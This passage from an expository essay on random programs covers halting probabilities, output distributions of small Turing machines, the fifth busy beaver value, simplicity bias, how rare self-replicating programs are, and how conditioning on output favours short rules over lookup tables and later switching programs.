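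To show that a substantially lower threshold fails, they use programs that read a number R and halt after a fixed multiple of R steps, plus a constant. An incompressible R can then produce an incompressible halting time. They also turn the theorem into an algorithm that runs a program up to a deadline and, if it hasn't halted by then, classifies it as never halting. The algorithm has an error estimate that improves with longer deadlines. This estimate is again a density of times, not a share of programs, so it doesn't measure how often the algorithm would be wrong about randomly drawn programs.

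### Machines that fall off the tape

Another way to pick a random program is to draw the rules of a Turing machine at random. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines with n states, a separate halt state, and a tape that has a left end and extends forever to the right. Each of the 2n rules picks one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols and one of two directions, so there are (4(n+1))^(2n) rule tables. All tables for a given n have the same size, so choosing uniformly among them gives a uniform prior over programs of one length.

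In about 13.5 per cent of large tables (1/e² in the limit), no rule leads to the halt state, so the machine can't halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that a fast algorithm can decide halting for a share of tables that tends to 1 as n grows. The algorithm simulates the machine for n steps and checks whether it has halted or run off the left end of the tape before repeating a state.

The proof treats the head as a random walker that starts on the leftmost square. When the machine enters a state for the first time, that state's rules are still undetermined, so half of the tables consistent with the computation so far move the head left and half move it right. George Pólya proved that a walk with equal chances of left and right eventually steps off the end with probability 1. If k is large enough, the walk almost certainly falls off within k steps. If the number of states, n, is large enough relative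 to k, the machine is very unlikely to repeat a state or reach the halt state in those steps, so the typical machine falls off its tape before it can begin to loop.

Convergence is slow. The probability that the walk stays on the tape for k steps is about √(2/πk), which is 8 per cent for 100 steps and 0.8 per cent for 10,000. Randomly chosen states begin to repeat after about √n steps, so even with a hundred million states about 1 per cent of machines are exceptions. Calude's slides on *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* cite a theorem of Rybalov that halting is undecidable on every set of machines whose exceptions become exponentially rare. This limits how far the result can be improved.

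Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off the tape as not halting, so under their definition the share of machines that halt tends to 0. If falling off counted as halting, the share would tend to 1.

The argument depends on the head falling off the end of the tape. On a tape that is infinite in both directions, this can't happen, so the walk continues until the machine returns to an earlier state. After that, some of its moves follow rules that are already fixed, so they are no longer like coin tosses. The proof also fails if a machine that reaches the left end can carry on. The proof does work on an infinite two-dimensional grid with one broken square that stops the machine, because a random walk in two dimensions also reaches every square with probability 1.

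For two-way tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee only the easy 13.5 per cent, and Bienvenu and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2015. Direct counts of small machines, described in the next section, can't show what happens as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide membership on some decidable set of density one. Calude and Desfontaines credit a paper of that title with proving that the result for one-way tapes depends on the choice of universal machine.

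Hamkins and Miasnikov find this dependence unsatisfactory and warn that harmless-looking conventions can determine what "almost all" programs do. For example, if C++ programs with syntax errors counted as programs that compute nothing, almost every C++ program would compute nothing.

### Lambda terms and combinators

The lambda calculus can compute the same functions as Turing machines but has no tape. Its programs, called terms, consist of variables, functions and applications. The function λx.M takes x and returns M, and the application M N gives N to M as input. Computation replaces (λx.M)N with a copy of M that has N in place of x. A term may contain several places where this step is possible, and it is strongly normalising if computation ends whatever order the steps are taken in. The term (λx.xx)(λx.xx) is not strongly normalising, because its only possible step turns it back into itself.

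Combinatory logic has no variables. Its terms, called combinators, are built by applying the symbols S, K and I to one another. K u v becomes u, I u becomes u, and S u v w becomes u w (v w). The combinator SII(SII) turns back into itself, like the lambda term above. One can translate each system into the other while preserving strong normalisation. Yet David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) proved in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* that, as size grows, the share of strongly normalising terms tends to 1 for lambda terms without free variables and to 0 for combinators.

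The difference arises because a small loop fits easily into a large term. A very large combinator has many places where SII(SII) could occur, each with the same small probability, so the loop almost certainly occurs somewhere. By the formula in the paper, only half of combinators with about 500,000 applications contain this particular loop, though other loops may appear at smaller sizes.

David and colleagues measure a lambda term's size by counting its functions (λs) and applications. Variables are not counted. A typical large term begins with many λs, and each variable further down can refer to any of them. The loop (λx.xx)(λx.xx) has size five. With m leading λs, there are 42 × m^6 ways to build a term of size five from applications and variables alone, or 42 million if m is 10. Since m grows with the size of the term, the loop becomes rarer faster than the number of places where it could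 appear grows.

A term without this one loop might still loop in a more complicated way, so David and colleagues also prove that typical terms have a restricted shape. If one draws such a term as a tree, the λs that bind variables lie along at most two branches, and their arrangement forces every reduction to end.

Translations between combinators and lambda terms preserve termination but not size. Translating a combinator into a lambda term lengthens it by at most a constant factor, but the resulting terms make up a vanishing share of all lambda terms. The usual translation from lambda terms to combinators increases size exponentially.

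David and colleagues asked what would happen if variables added to a term's size. Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, answered this for Nicolaas de Bruijn's notation, which replaces each variable's name with the number of λs between it and the λ that binds it. They count this distance towards the term's size, so variables tend to stay near the λs that bind them, and almost every large term contains a small self-contained loop. Almost no large term is therefore strongly normalising. About 12.8 per cent of large terms have no free variables, a large enough share that almost none of those is strongly normalising either.

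A term that isn't strongly normalising may still finish under some orders of reduction, because a function can discard the part that contains the loop. In the same model, about 42 per cent of large terms are already in head normal form, so an evaluator that reduces only the outermost function stops immediately. If those terms count as having halted, the halting fraction is about 42 per cent or more instead of zero.

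In *Counting Terms in the Binary Lambda Calculus*, Grygiel and Lescanne (2014) measure terms in bits, using John Tromp's encoding. In this encoding, λ is 00, an application is 01, and a variable is a row of 1s, one for each step outward to its λ, followed by a 0. They consider it realistic for a variable's size to grow with its distance from its λ, because compilers keep variables in a stack and the deeper ones take longer to reach. The loop takes 18 bits, and the same counting argument shows that almost all long terms contain it. In *On the number of lambda terms with prescribed size*, Gittenberger and Gołębiewski (2015) disproved a conjecture of Grygiel and Lescanne that would have implied that the share of terms without free variables tends to zero.

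These results concern terms that use all n bits. The number of such terms grows like 1.963^n, slightly more slowly than the 2^n strings, and at 100 bits only about one string in 6,000 is a complete term. But because the encoding is prefix-free, we can draw from all the strings and treat unused bits as padding. Half of the strings start with a 1 and encode a bare variable. The average term has four symbols, counting λs, applications and variables, and for long strings about 86 per cent of draws give terms shorter than the 18-bit loop. Allowing padding therefore changes the typical program from one that contains the loop to one that is too short to contain it.

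### Optimal machines

Bienvenu and colleagues proved that, on every optimal plain machine, no computable sequence of guesses gets arbitrarily close to the share of programs of at most n bits that halt. For each sequence, the error stays above some fixed positive amount for all sufficiently large n.

The proof uses a fact from the previous section, that the number of halting programs of at most n bits has no description much shorter than n bits, even for a computer that is given n. With that number, the computer could run all the programs until that many had halted, list their outputs, and name a string that none of them prints. A short description of the number would therefore give a short program that prints this string, which is a contradiction. If a computable guess came within 2^-d of the true share of programs that halt, it would give the number of halting programs to within about 2^(n-d).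 About n - d more bits, plus a short description of d, would then specify the number exactly, so d can't be large.

This means the share has no limit. The guesses could run through 0, 1/2, 1, then 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, and so on in ever finer steps. If the share approached some number, these guesses would come arbitrarily close to the share again and again. The share of programs of exactly n bits can't have a limit either, since the share for all lengths up to n would then approach the same limit.

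A similar argument limits algorithms that try to decide halting. On an optimal machine, every algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, fails on at least some fixed positive share of the programs of at most n bits, for all large n. One algorithm runs each program for 2^(3n) steps and classifies those still running as never halting. Its only mistakes are programs that halt after the deadline, so these must make up at least a fixed positive share. The same holds for any other computable deadline. The idling machine described earlier is one example, but this happens on every optimal plain machine. However, for any positive target error rate, some algorithm achieves it at infinitely many lengths.

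This is compatible with the result for one-way tapes because random rule tables are not an optimal language. On the standard optimal machine, the same share of programs at every length begins with the header for a given machine. A random rule table contains a working copy of that machine only if particular rules lead to particular states, and the probability of this falls towards zero as the number of states grows.

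Bienvenu and colleagues also estimate how long most of the halting programs take to finish. They use the busy beaver function BB(n), the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits, which grows faster than any computable function. It takes at least about BB(k) steps, with a logarithmic correction to k, until at most 2^(n-k) halting programs are still running, and about BB(k + K(n)) steps are enough. For example, after BB(n/2) steps, 2^(n/2) halting programs are still running, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, that would be around 10^15 programs out of some 10^30.

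## What do randomly chosen programs output, and how rare are useful ones?

In the small languages that researchers have been able to sample, most randomly chosen programs print something very short, ignore their input or never halt. A program that does something useful, such as copying itself, turns up about once in ten to thirty million draws in several of these languages. The rate depends heavily on how one draws the programs, and a search that rewards partial success can find useful ones much sooner.

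### Running every small Turing machine

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, worked out what every Turing machine with five states and two symbols prints when started on a blank tape that is infinite in both directions, apart from a few slow machines. Each machine has ten rules. A rule writes one of the two symbols and then either halts or moves left or right into one of the five states, which makes 22 options. There are therefore 22^10 machines, about 2.66 × 10^13, and counting outputs over all of them gives the output distribution of a machine drawn uniformly at random.

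A machine's output is the stretch of tape its head has visited by the time it halts. Mirror-image machines give mirror-image outputs, so this and similar shortcuts reduced the tables that needed checking to 4/11 of the total. Checking them still took 18 days on 25 processors, with a limit of 500 steps per machine.

The machines that halted printed 99,608 different strings, from 1 to 49 bits long. The strings "0" and "1" each accounted for 17.5 per cent of the outputs, the four two-bit strings for 10.0 per cent each, and the eight three-bit strings for 2.2 to 2.4 per cent each. Together, these 14 strings made up 93 per cent of all outputs.

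Padding explains the one-bit outputs. The head moves at every step except the last, so a machine prints a single bit only if its first rule halts. Two of the 22 options for that rule halt, and the other nine rules are then padding and can be anything, so 1/11 of all tables print one bit. Since one-bit strings make up 35.0 per cent of the outputs, about 26 per cent of all tables must halt within 500 steps. Soler-Toscano and colleagues' counts for four-state machines imply a figure of 27 per cent.

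Among strings of the same length, more regular ones tend to be more frequent. The most frequent seven-bit strings are 0000000 and 1111111, followed by 1000000 and its variants, and then 0101010. The least frequent are 0001011 and its variants. The string 0011100 is in the second-lowest of the 31 frequency groups, even though it is symmetrical.

To check the 500-step limit, Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted after step 500. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated from it that the limit missed about 6 × 10^-173 of the halting machines. This estimate is far too low, because the 50 late machines are nearly 2 × 10^-8 of those that halted in the sample. That fraction is tiny, but it is larger than the frequency of the rarest string, about 10^-9, so the bottom of the ranking is unreliable.

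The four-state machines print only 1,832 different strings, and ranking these by frequency gives a similar order for both sets of machines, with a rank correlation of 0.93. No string's estimated complexity (-log2 of its frequency) differs by more than about five bits between the two sets, which is a factor of 32 in frequency. Soler-Toscano and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method is robust. However, both sets use the same format for rules, so their agreement can't show how much the ranking depends on the format. Better evidence comes from earlier work in which two of the same researchers compared Turing machines with quite different systems, such as cellular automata, and found that the rankings correlated to varying degrees.

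### What the other machines do

A machine that never halts adds nothing to these output counts, but its behaviour can still be studied. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, to prove that the longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. This number is the fifth busy beaver value. The proof required classifying the behaviour of every five-state machine to establish whether it halts.

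Their format has 21 options per rule instead of 22, because it treats a missing rule as the instruction to halt. This gives 21^10 tables, or about 1.67 × 10^13. To avoid examining each one, the proof starts with an empty table, runs the machine, and adds a rule only when the machine reaches a missing one. If the machine never uses the remaining rules, one proof covers every way of filling them in. The proof also treats machines as identical if they differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, each representing about 92,000 tables on average.

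| Behaviour | Machines |
|---|---|
| Halts | 48,379,894 |
| Never halts, shown by a test for loops | 126,994,099 |
| Never halts, shown by other general methods | 6,011,783 |
| Never halts, shown by an individual proof | 13 |

About 27 per cent of the machines on this list halt. This is close to the 26 per cent in the uniform draw only by coincidence, because some entries represent far more tables than others. For example, a machine whose first rule writes 0, moves right and stays in the same state will move right for ever. It is a single entry on the list but accounts for 1/21 of all the tables.

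More than 95 per cent of the machines that never halt are stuck in loops. Some return to exactly the same configuration again and again. Others repeat the same steps while shifting along the tape. Blanchard and colleagues call these translated cyclers and estimate that they make up about 80 per cent of the list, but this is too high, because only 73 per cent of the machines on the list never halt.

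The other general methods mostly look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can't leave. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. Many of these machines behave in recognisable ways. "Bouncers" sweep back and forth across a growing pattern, "counters" write successive numbers in base 2, base 3 or base 3/2, and some machines draw fractals.

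The 13 machines that needed individual proofs behave more strangely. One starts looping only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps. Another keeps two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence, and would halt if they ever went out of sync. Nobody designed these machines, so ten rules can produce intricate behaviour by chance, though very rarely.

The corresponding list for six states has about 33 billion machines, of which about 1,214 remained undecided in 2025. One of these, Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of whole numbers ever contains more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. Probabilistic reasoning suggests that this almost certainly never happens, but no one had found a proof.

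### Simplicity bias outside universal machines

Levin's coding theorem is hard to apply in practice because no algorithm can compute K(x) and most systems that scientists study aren't universal machines. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that avoids both problems.

Suppose a computable rule f turns each of 2^n equally probable inputs into an output. A program that contains f and n can run f on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities. It can then assign each output x a codeword of about -log2 P(x) bits, much as in the proof of Levin's theorem. The program and the codeword together describe x, so K(x) is at most -log2 P(x) plus the length of the program and a constant. If f and n have short descriptions, any high-probability output is therefore simple.

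To make this usable, Dingle and colleagues replaced K(x) with a computable estimate, K̃(x), and allowed for two constants that depend on the system:

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(x) - b).

This bound describes a tendency they call simplicity bias. Their estimate K̃(x) uses a method from file compression. It splits the output string into segments, each a new pattern, and multiplies the number of segments by log2 of the string's length. A repetitive string has few segments and gets a low score.

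The constant a sets how steeply the bound falls. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the bound reaches about 1/N for the most complex outputs, where N is the number of possible outputs. In one of their examples, a model of financial trading, the outputs are 40-bit strings, so N is 2^40. Their value of 0.60 for a implies that the most complex strings have complexity scores of about 67, since 40/67 is 0.60. The default value of b is 0, but they usually adjusted it with sampled data.

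| System | Random input | Output | a | b | Share of outputs that take up half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 nucleotides | The pattern of bonds | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Daily biological clock | 15 parameters of a set of equations | Whether a concentration is rising or falling at 50 times | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Financial trading | Random market movements | Whether a price is above or below a reference level at 40 times | 0.60 | -4.38 | 0.6% |
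| Plant growth | Growth rules of up to nine symbols | A branching shape | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

With a = 0.32, two RNA structures whose scores differ by 50 have bounds that differ by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000. In the biological clock model, most points from random sampling were within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound. The slope is the more impressive part of the fit, because the data largely set the height. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems in which researchers have since found simplicity bias, including protein structures, finite-state machines and neural networks.

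Simplicity bias requires f to have a short description. Dingle and colleagues also tested a map that multiplies 32 input bits by a grid of 1,024 numbers, each randomly +1 or -1, and converts each of the 32 results to 1 or 0 according to its sign. Half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these outputs depended on the particular numbers in the grid and were no simpler than the others. When the researchers instead built the grid by shifting one simple row along by one place at a time, so that a short description could specify the whole grid, simplicity bias appeared.

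### Simple outputs that rarely occur

The bound limits how probable a complex output can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple output is probable. Levin's theorem guarantees this for universal machines. A less powerful system may be bad at producing a particular simple pattern, and all the systems in the table have many simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compare two symmetrical structures formed by RNA sequences of 15 nucleotides. Both have an estimated complexity of 21.4, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are hard for RNA to form, and only specially ordered sequences produce it.

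They argue that this holds in general, and that outputs far below the bound must come from unusually simple inputs. One can describe any input by naming its output x and then giving its position in the list of inputs that produce x. This takes about K(x) bits plus log2 of the number of such inputs. If the probability of x is 2^-Δ times the bound, the list is shorter by the same factor, and the description takes about n - Δ bits instead of n. Only about one n-bit input in 2^Δ has a description that short, so the total probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound is at most about 2^(1-Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this is about 1/512.

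Dingle and colleagues checked this on systems small enough to run every input, including a finite-state transducer (a machine with a small fixed memory that turns one string into another) with 2^30 inputs. The total probability fell with distance from the bound roughly as predicted. So a randomly chosen input will probably produce an output close to the bound, although an output chosen at random from the list of possible outputs may well be far below it.

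Even with simplicity bias, a random draw may be unlikely to give one of the simplest outputs. Each complex output is improbable, but there may be so many of them that together they are more probable than the simple ones. For the five-state Turing machines, the shortest outputs do dominate, but showing this requires counting because the bound alone doesn't imply it.

### What long programs do with their inputs

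Langdon (2002), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, studied programs of the kind used in genetic programming, a method that evolves programs by mutation and selection. He considered lists of instructions without recursion and found that most of them compute constant functions, meaning that each program's output doesn't depend on its input. The rest mostly compute simple functions.

A machine with one bit of memory shows why. The bit holds the input at the start and the output at the end, and the machine has four instructions: keep the bit, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. A single "set" instruction permanently erases the input. If a program has ten random instructions, the probability that none of them is a "set" is 2^-10, so only about one program in 1,000 depends on its input. With more memory, the loss takes longer, but once an instruction leaves the memory in the same state for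 two different inputs, the program's output is the same for both.

There are 2^(m2^n) possible functions from n input bits to m output bits, yet a long random program almost certainly computes one of the 2^m constant functions. This result requires that programs can overwrite their inputs and that they carry out all their instructions. On a self-delimiting machine, a given short core accounts for the same fraction of programs however long the programs are.

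Removing the two "set" instructions from the tiny machine leaves "keep" and "flip", which are both reversible. A random program is then equally likely to copy its input or to flip it. *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* (Langdon, 2018) proves a general version of this result for circuits of reversible gates. Each gate rearranges the possible contents of the memory without merging any of them. As one adds random gates, all the rearrangements they can produce become equally probable. A uniform prior over long reversible circuits is therefore close to a uniform prior over reversible functions, which gives simple functions no extra probability.

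As randomly drawn programs get longer, they can end up computing almost nothing but constants if the instructions destroy information, or nearly patternless functions if they don't, and the typical long program is useless in both cases.

### Random programs as training data

Researchers have also trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used universal Turing machines to generate this data. The aim was to train a network to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, which averages over the programs that fit the data so far. Computing this average directly would require running an enormous number of programs. A network that learns to predict the outputs of many random programs well has to approximate the average without running them.

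Grau-Moya and colleagues report that the output of randomly chosen programs is valuable training data, and that networks can learn general prediction strategies from it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust these learned predictors are. The counts of small Turing machines suggest a practical difficulty. If a language behaved like the five-state machines, nearly all halting programs would print three bits or fewer, and a network would learn little from them.

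### Measuring rarity in bits

Functional information measures how rare useful programs are. Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced the idea for biological molecules, and Robert Hazen and coworkers gave it a general form in 2007. If a fraction F of all possible configurations perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard, the functional information is -log2 F. It is 1 bit if half of all programs meet the standard, and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* calls the standard the "degree of function", which might be the speed of a reaction or, for a program, the number of test cases it gets right.

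One example is self-replication in Avida, a simulated world in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Each instruction in a program is one of 26 possible instructions. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) tested one billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 that copied themselves. F is therefore about 5.8 × 10^-8, and the functional information is about 24.0 bits. Specifying one instruction takes 4.7 bits, so finding a self-replicator is about as improbable as getting five particular instructions right by chance. If all 15 had to be right, the functional information would be 70.5 bits, and finding a self-replicator would take about 50,000 years at a billion tests per second.

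How rare self-replicators are depends partly on the language. According to the same paper, they would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "copy the whole program". Avida's designers originally supplied a hand-written replicator because they assumed random drawing would never produce one. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), the instruction set has changed since 1993, and random drawing does find replicators with the current one.

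Even in a fixed language, how programs are drawn matters. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) studied self-replicators in a language of the same name, where a program is a string of 64 bytes that can rewrite itself as it runs. Only a small fraction of the 256 byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. To test a program, they had it copy itself over random bytes five times in a row in each of nine separate trials. It counted as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its bytes reappeared in the same positions in at least three trials.

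When they drew every byte uniformly, they found one self-replicator per 29 million programs. When they gave each byte an even chance of being an instruction, they found one per 450,000. When they favoured the value 64 as well as the instructions, because it helps a program line up the position it reads from with the one it writes to, the rate rose to one per 94,000, about 300 times the uniform rate.

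The functional information of Langdon's reversible circuits depends on how well they must perform. He tested them on the six-bit multiplexer, in which two address bits determine which of four data bits becomes the output. A circuit's score is the number of the 64 possible inputs for which it gives the right answer. In long random circuits with at least one spare wire, each answer is right with probability about 1/2. A score of at least 32 then carries 0.9 bits of functional information, a score of at least 56 carries 31.7 bits, and a perfect score carries 64 bits.

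Short circuits do much better. Langdon sampled at least 100 million random circuits without spare wires at each size. No circuit with fewer than five gates solved the problem. The share of solutions was about 3 in 100 million at five gates, rose to about 10 in 100 million at ten gates, and then fell. If he sampled only 100 million circuits at each size, these shares come from only about three to ten solutions each, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

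| What one draws | What counts as success | Share that succeed | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida programs of 15 instructions | Self-replication | 1 in 17 million | 24.0 bits |
| BFF programs, uniform bytes | Self-replication | 1 in 29 million | 24.8 bits |
| BFF programs, half the bytes instructions | Self-replication | 1 in 450,000 | 18.8 bits |
| BFF programs, half the bytes instructions or 64 | Self-replication | 1 in 94,000 | 16.5 bits |
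| Reversible circuits of ten gates | Perfect multiplexer | 1 in 10 million | 23.3 bits |
| Very long reversible circuits | Perfect multiplexer | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 bits |

### Rarity and the difficulty of search

Functional information determines the expected number of random draws needed to find a successful program, which is about 17 million at 24 bits. A search that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next program may need far fewer.

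Random drawing found no perfect multiplexer in more than 10 million circuits with one or six spare wires, but all ten of Langdon's evolutionary runs found one. Each run used a population of 500 circuits, each with 20 gates and six spare wires. In each generation, circuits with higher scores were more likely to leave descendants, and each descendant differed from its parent in one connection. The runs took between 30 and 220 generations to find a perfect multiplexer, and Langdon estimates that finding one this way requires about 87,000 circuits.

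A hill climber, which changes one gate at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves, succeeded in one run out of ten on the same circuits. It usually got stuck at a score of 56 or below, where no single change improved the score. On minimal circuits with five gates and no spare wires, the hill climber failed every time, and the evolving population succeeded in four runs out of ten. The larger circuits were therefore easier for evolution, even though random drawing found solutions only among the small ones, at about 3 per 100 million. The extra gates and wires seem to leave more routes by which small changes can lead to a solution, although Langdon couldn't tell whether the gates or the wires were responsible.

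Evolution could improve circuits gradually here because a circuit that gets 50 cases right scores higher than one that gets 40 right. When a function offers no partial credit, search has much less of an advantage. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started with a "soup" of random programs and set no goal. In the BFF version, the computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. The soup changes over time because programs can overwrite themselves and each other. Self-replicators tended to arise and take over, even without random mutations.

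This might suggest that interaction between programs is a good way of finding self-replicators, and *Computational Life* argued that it was. Knierim and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, later tested the idea. Over 100 runs, the first self-replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction produces two changed programs to test, which makes 5 million programs, about a sixth of the number that uniform random drawing needs. But drawing bytes with an even chance of being an instruction needs only 450,000 programs, and the best mixture needs 94,000, about 1/53 of what the soup needs. (Their own figure of 25 for this comparison seems to count interactions instead of programs.)

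The soup's advantage over the uniform draw could come largely from its changing mix of bytes. Knierim and colleagues recorded how often the soup was writing each byte shortly before a self-replicator took over. When they drew programs using those frequencies, they needed 1.7 million programs per self-replicator, about a third as many as the soup. They conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful search method.

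Interaction affects whether self-replicators spread after they appear. In runs that blocked the steps copying several separate pieces of code together, self-replicators still appeared, usually with only a modest delay, but they no longer took over the soup. In a collection of programs that never interact, a self-replicator can't spread at all. The dominance of self-replicators at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence of how common they are among random programs.

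Small random mutations don't necessarily help either. With uniform bytes and a 1/200 chance of changing each byte at each step, Knierim and colleagues had to test 950 million programs per self-replicator, over 30 times as many as with fresh draws. At that rate, a step selects no byte for change in about 73 per cent of programs, so most tests repeat an earlier one. Staying close to the previous program wastes effort when there is no score to identify improvements.

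*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) tried to measure how the rarity of working programs affects the number of generations evolution needs to find one. In one of its systems, the task is to sort a list using a program of five statements, each either a loop or an instruction to compare two numbers and swap them if they are out of order. In two program-like systems, the number of generations needed was roughly proportional to 1/√D, where D is the share of programs that work. If D falls by a factor of 10,000, random drawing takes 10,000 times as long, but evolution that follows this pattern needs only 100 times as many generations. Two systems are too few to establish a general law, and the pattern can't hold for problems on which every wrong program scores the same.

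The solution a search finds can also affect what evolves from it. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) generated every self-replicator of the shortest possible length in Avida. A self-replicator's capacity to evolve further depended on how its instructions were arranged. When the self-replicators competed with one another, some were more likely than others to take over the population. A uniform draw from the complete list gives each one the same probability, but evolution strongly favours some of them.

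## What does a typical program do beyond the output it was selected for?

A program is typical here if, after we condition on the output, most of the probability is on programs that behave the same way. If a short rule accounts for the output, most of the programs that produce it go on following that rule, but a minority depart from it later. The main theorem on the subject limits how many errors that minority can cause a predictor to make, but not when the errors occur.

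### What conditioning leaves

Suppose a monotone machine, which can keep printing forever, runs a program of n uniformly random bits, and we learn that its output begins with x. The core is now the part of the program that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. A core of k bits still begins 2^(n-k) of the n-bit programs, so after conditioning on x, each possible core has a probability proportional to 2^-k. Drawing a program that prints x therefore amounts to choosing a core with these weights and then tossing a fair coin for each of the other n - k bits.

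The machine may read some of those other bits after it has printed x, so they aren't always padding. They are still fair coin tosses, because x carries no information about them. In the four-bit toy language, for example, if the first output bit is 0, the core is either 00 or 10. The machine ignores the last two bits after 00 but prints them after 10.

### A rule against a table

Suppose the machine has printed 1,000 bits, and two cores could have produced them. The first is a 100-bit rule that generates the bits and continues without reading any more input. The second is a lookup table of 1,050 bits in total, with a 50-bit instruction to copy the input to the output, followed by the 1,000 bits. Among programs of 2,000 bits, the rule has 2^1900 versions and the table has 2^950, so the odds in favour of the rule are 2^950 to 1, or about 10^286 to 1.

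The two cores also differ in what they output after the thousandth bit. The rule determines the next bit, but the table has no stored data left, so the machine copies the next unread bit of the program, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (A table that halts after the thousandth bit has no next bit, and it needs a few more bits to specify where to stop.) A program drawn uniformly from these will almost certainly continue the rule.

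If the 1,000 bits had come from coin tosses, there would probably be no rule to find. No core would then be much shorter than the table, and a typical program would print more bits that look like coin tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly notes that the prior automatically penalises a theory built to fit known evidence if it simply stores that evidence, because the theory must then be at least as complex as the evidence.

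A program can also store part of the data and compute the rest. Suppose a 30-bit rule gets 995 of the 1,000 bits right. Specifying a position among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the rule and a list of its five mistakes take about 80 bits. If the instructions for using the list take fewer than 20 bits, this combination outweighs the exact 100-bit rule, and a typical program will follow the simpler rule at the next step. More data would correct this. If the simpler rule keeps making a mistake every 200 bits or so, each mistake adds at least ten bits to the list, and the exact rule soon has far more weight.

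### How much weight the shortest core has

For outputs after which the machine halts, Levin's coding theorem limits the total weight of all the cores for x to c × 2^-K(x), where c is the same for every string. The shortest core weighs 2^-K(x), so its share after conditioning is at least 1/c, which may be far less than half. Bédard imagines a 50-bit string with three shortest programs and four that are one bit longer. Together they weigh 3 + 4/2 = 5 times as much as one shortest program, so no single program can have more than a fifth of the total. *A Philosophical Treatise* describes the shortest program as dominating the sum, which is true only up to the constant c.

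The theorem also limits the number of near-shortest programs. A core that is d bits longer than the shortest has 2^-d times the weight, so a string can have at most c × 2^d such cores. In particular, no string has more than c shortest programs, however long the string is.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a sharper count, showing that x has 2^(n - K(x,n)) cores of n bits, up to a constant factor, where K(x,n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and the number n. The proof constructs many of these cores by taking a short program and adding bits that the machine reads but doesn't use. The cores that are d bits longer than the shortest therefore have a combined weight of at least about 2^-K(d) times that of the shortest, a factor that for most d falls only slightly faster than 1/d. So a randomly drawn core may be much longer than the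 shortest one and still do the same thing, because the extra bits are dead code.

The constant share isn't guaranteed when x is only the beginning of a longer output. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that Péter Gács disproved Levin's conjecture that it was. On monotone machines, the shortest core's share can be arbitrarily small, depending on the string. But when a fixed rule generates the sequence, the rule's share never decreases as the data grow, because its weight stays the same while the total weight of the programs that fit never rises.

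### Programs that change course

A program that follows the rule until step t and then does something else is a more serious alternative to the rule than the table is. After 1,000 bits of data, every such program with t of at least 1,000 still fits. It needs the rule's 100 bits, s bits to count steps and specify what to do after the switch, and d bits to describe t, so its weight is 2^-(s+d) times the rule's.

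A simple way to describe t is to write its number of binary digits in the doubled code described earlier, then the digits themselves. A power of two or ten can be described more briefly by giving only its exponent. The table compares five switching times, leaving out the factor 2^-s and the few bits that specify the notation.

| Last step before the switch | Description | Bits for t | Weight relative to the rule |
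|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^3 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 1,001 | All its digits | 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| 982,093 | All its digits | 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10^6 | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^20 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 |

Switching times with short descriptions have the most weight, whether or not they come early. A switch after a million steps has about 16 million times the weight of a switch after 982,093. Data that fit the rule don't change the odds between the rule and a later switch, because conditioning removes only programs whose output has already differed from the data. After 999,999 bits, a program that switches at a million has the same weight relative to the rule as it had before the first bit. This calculation doesn't require the switch to have a purpose, though the next section considers programs in which an agent might choose when to switch.

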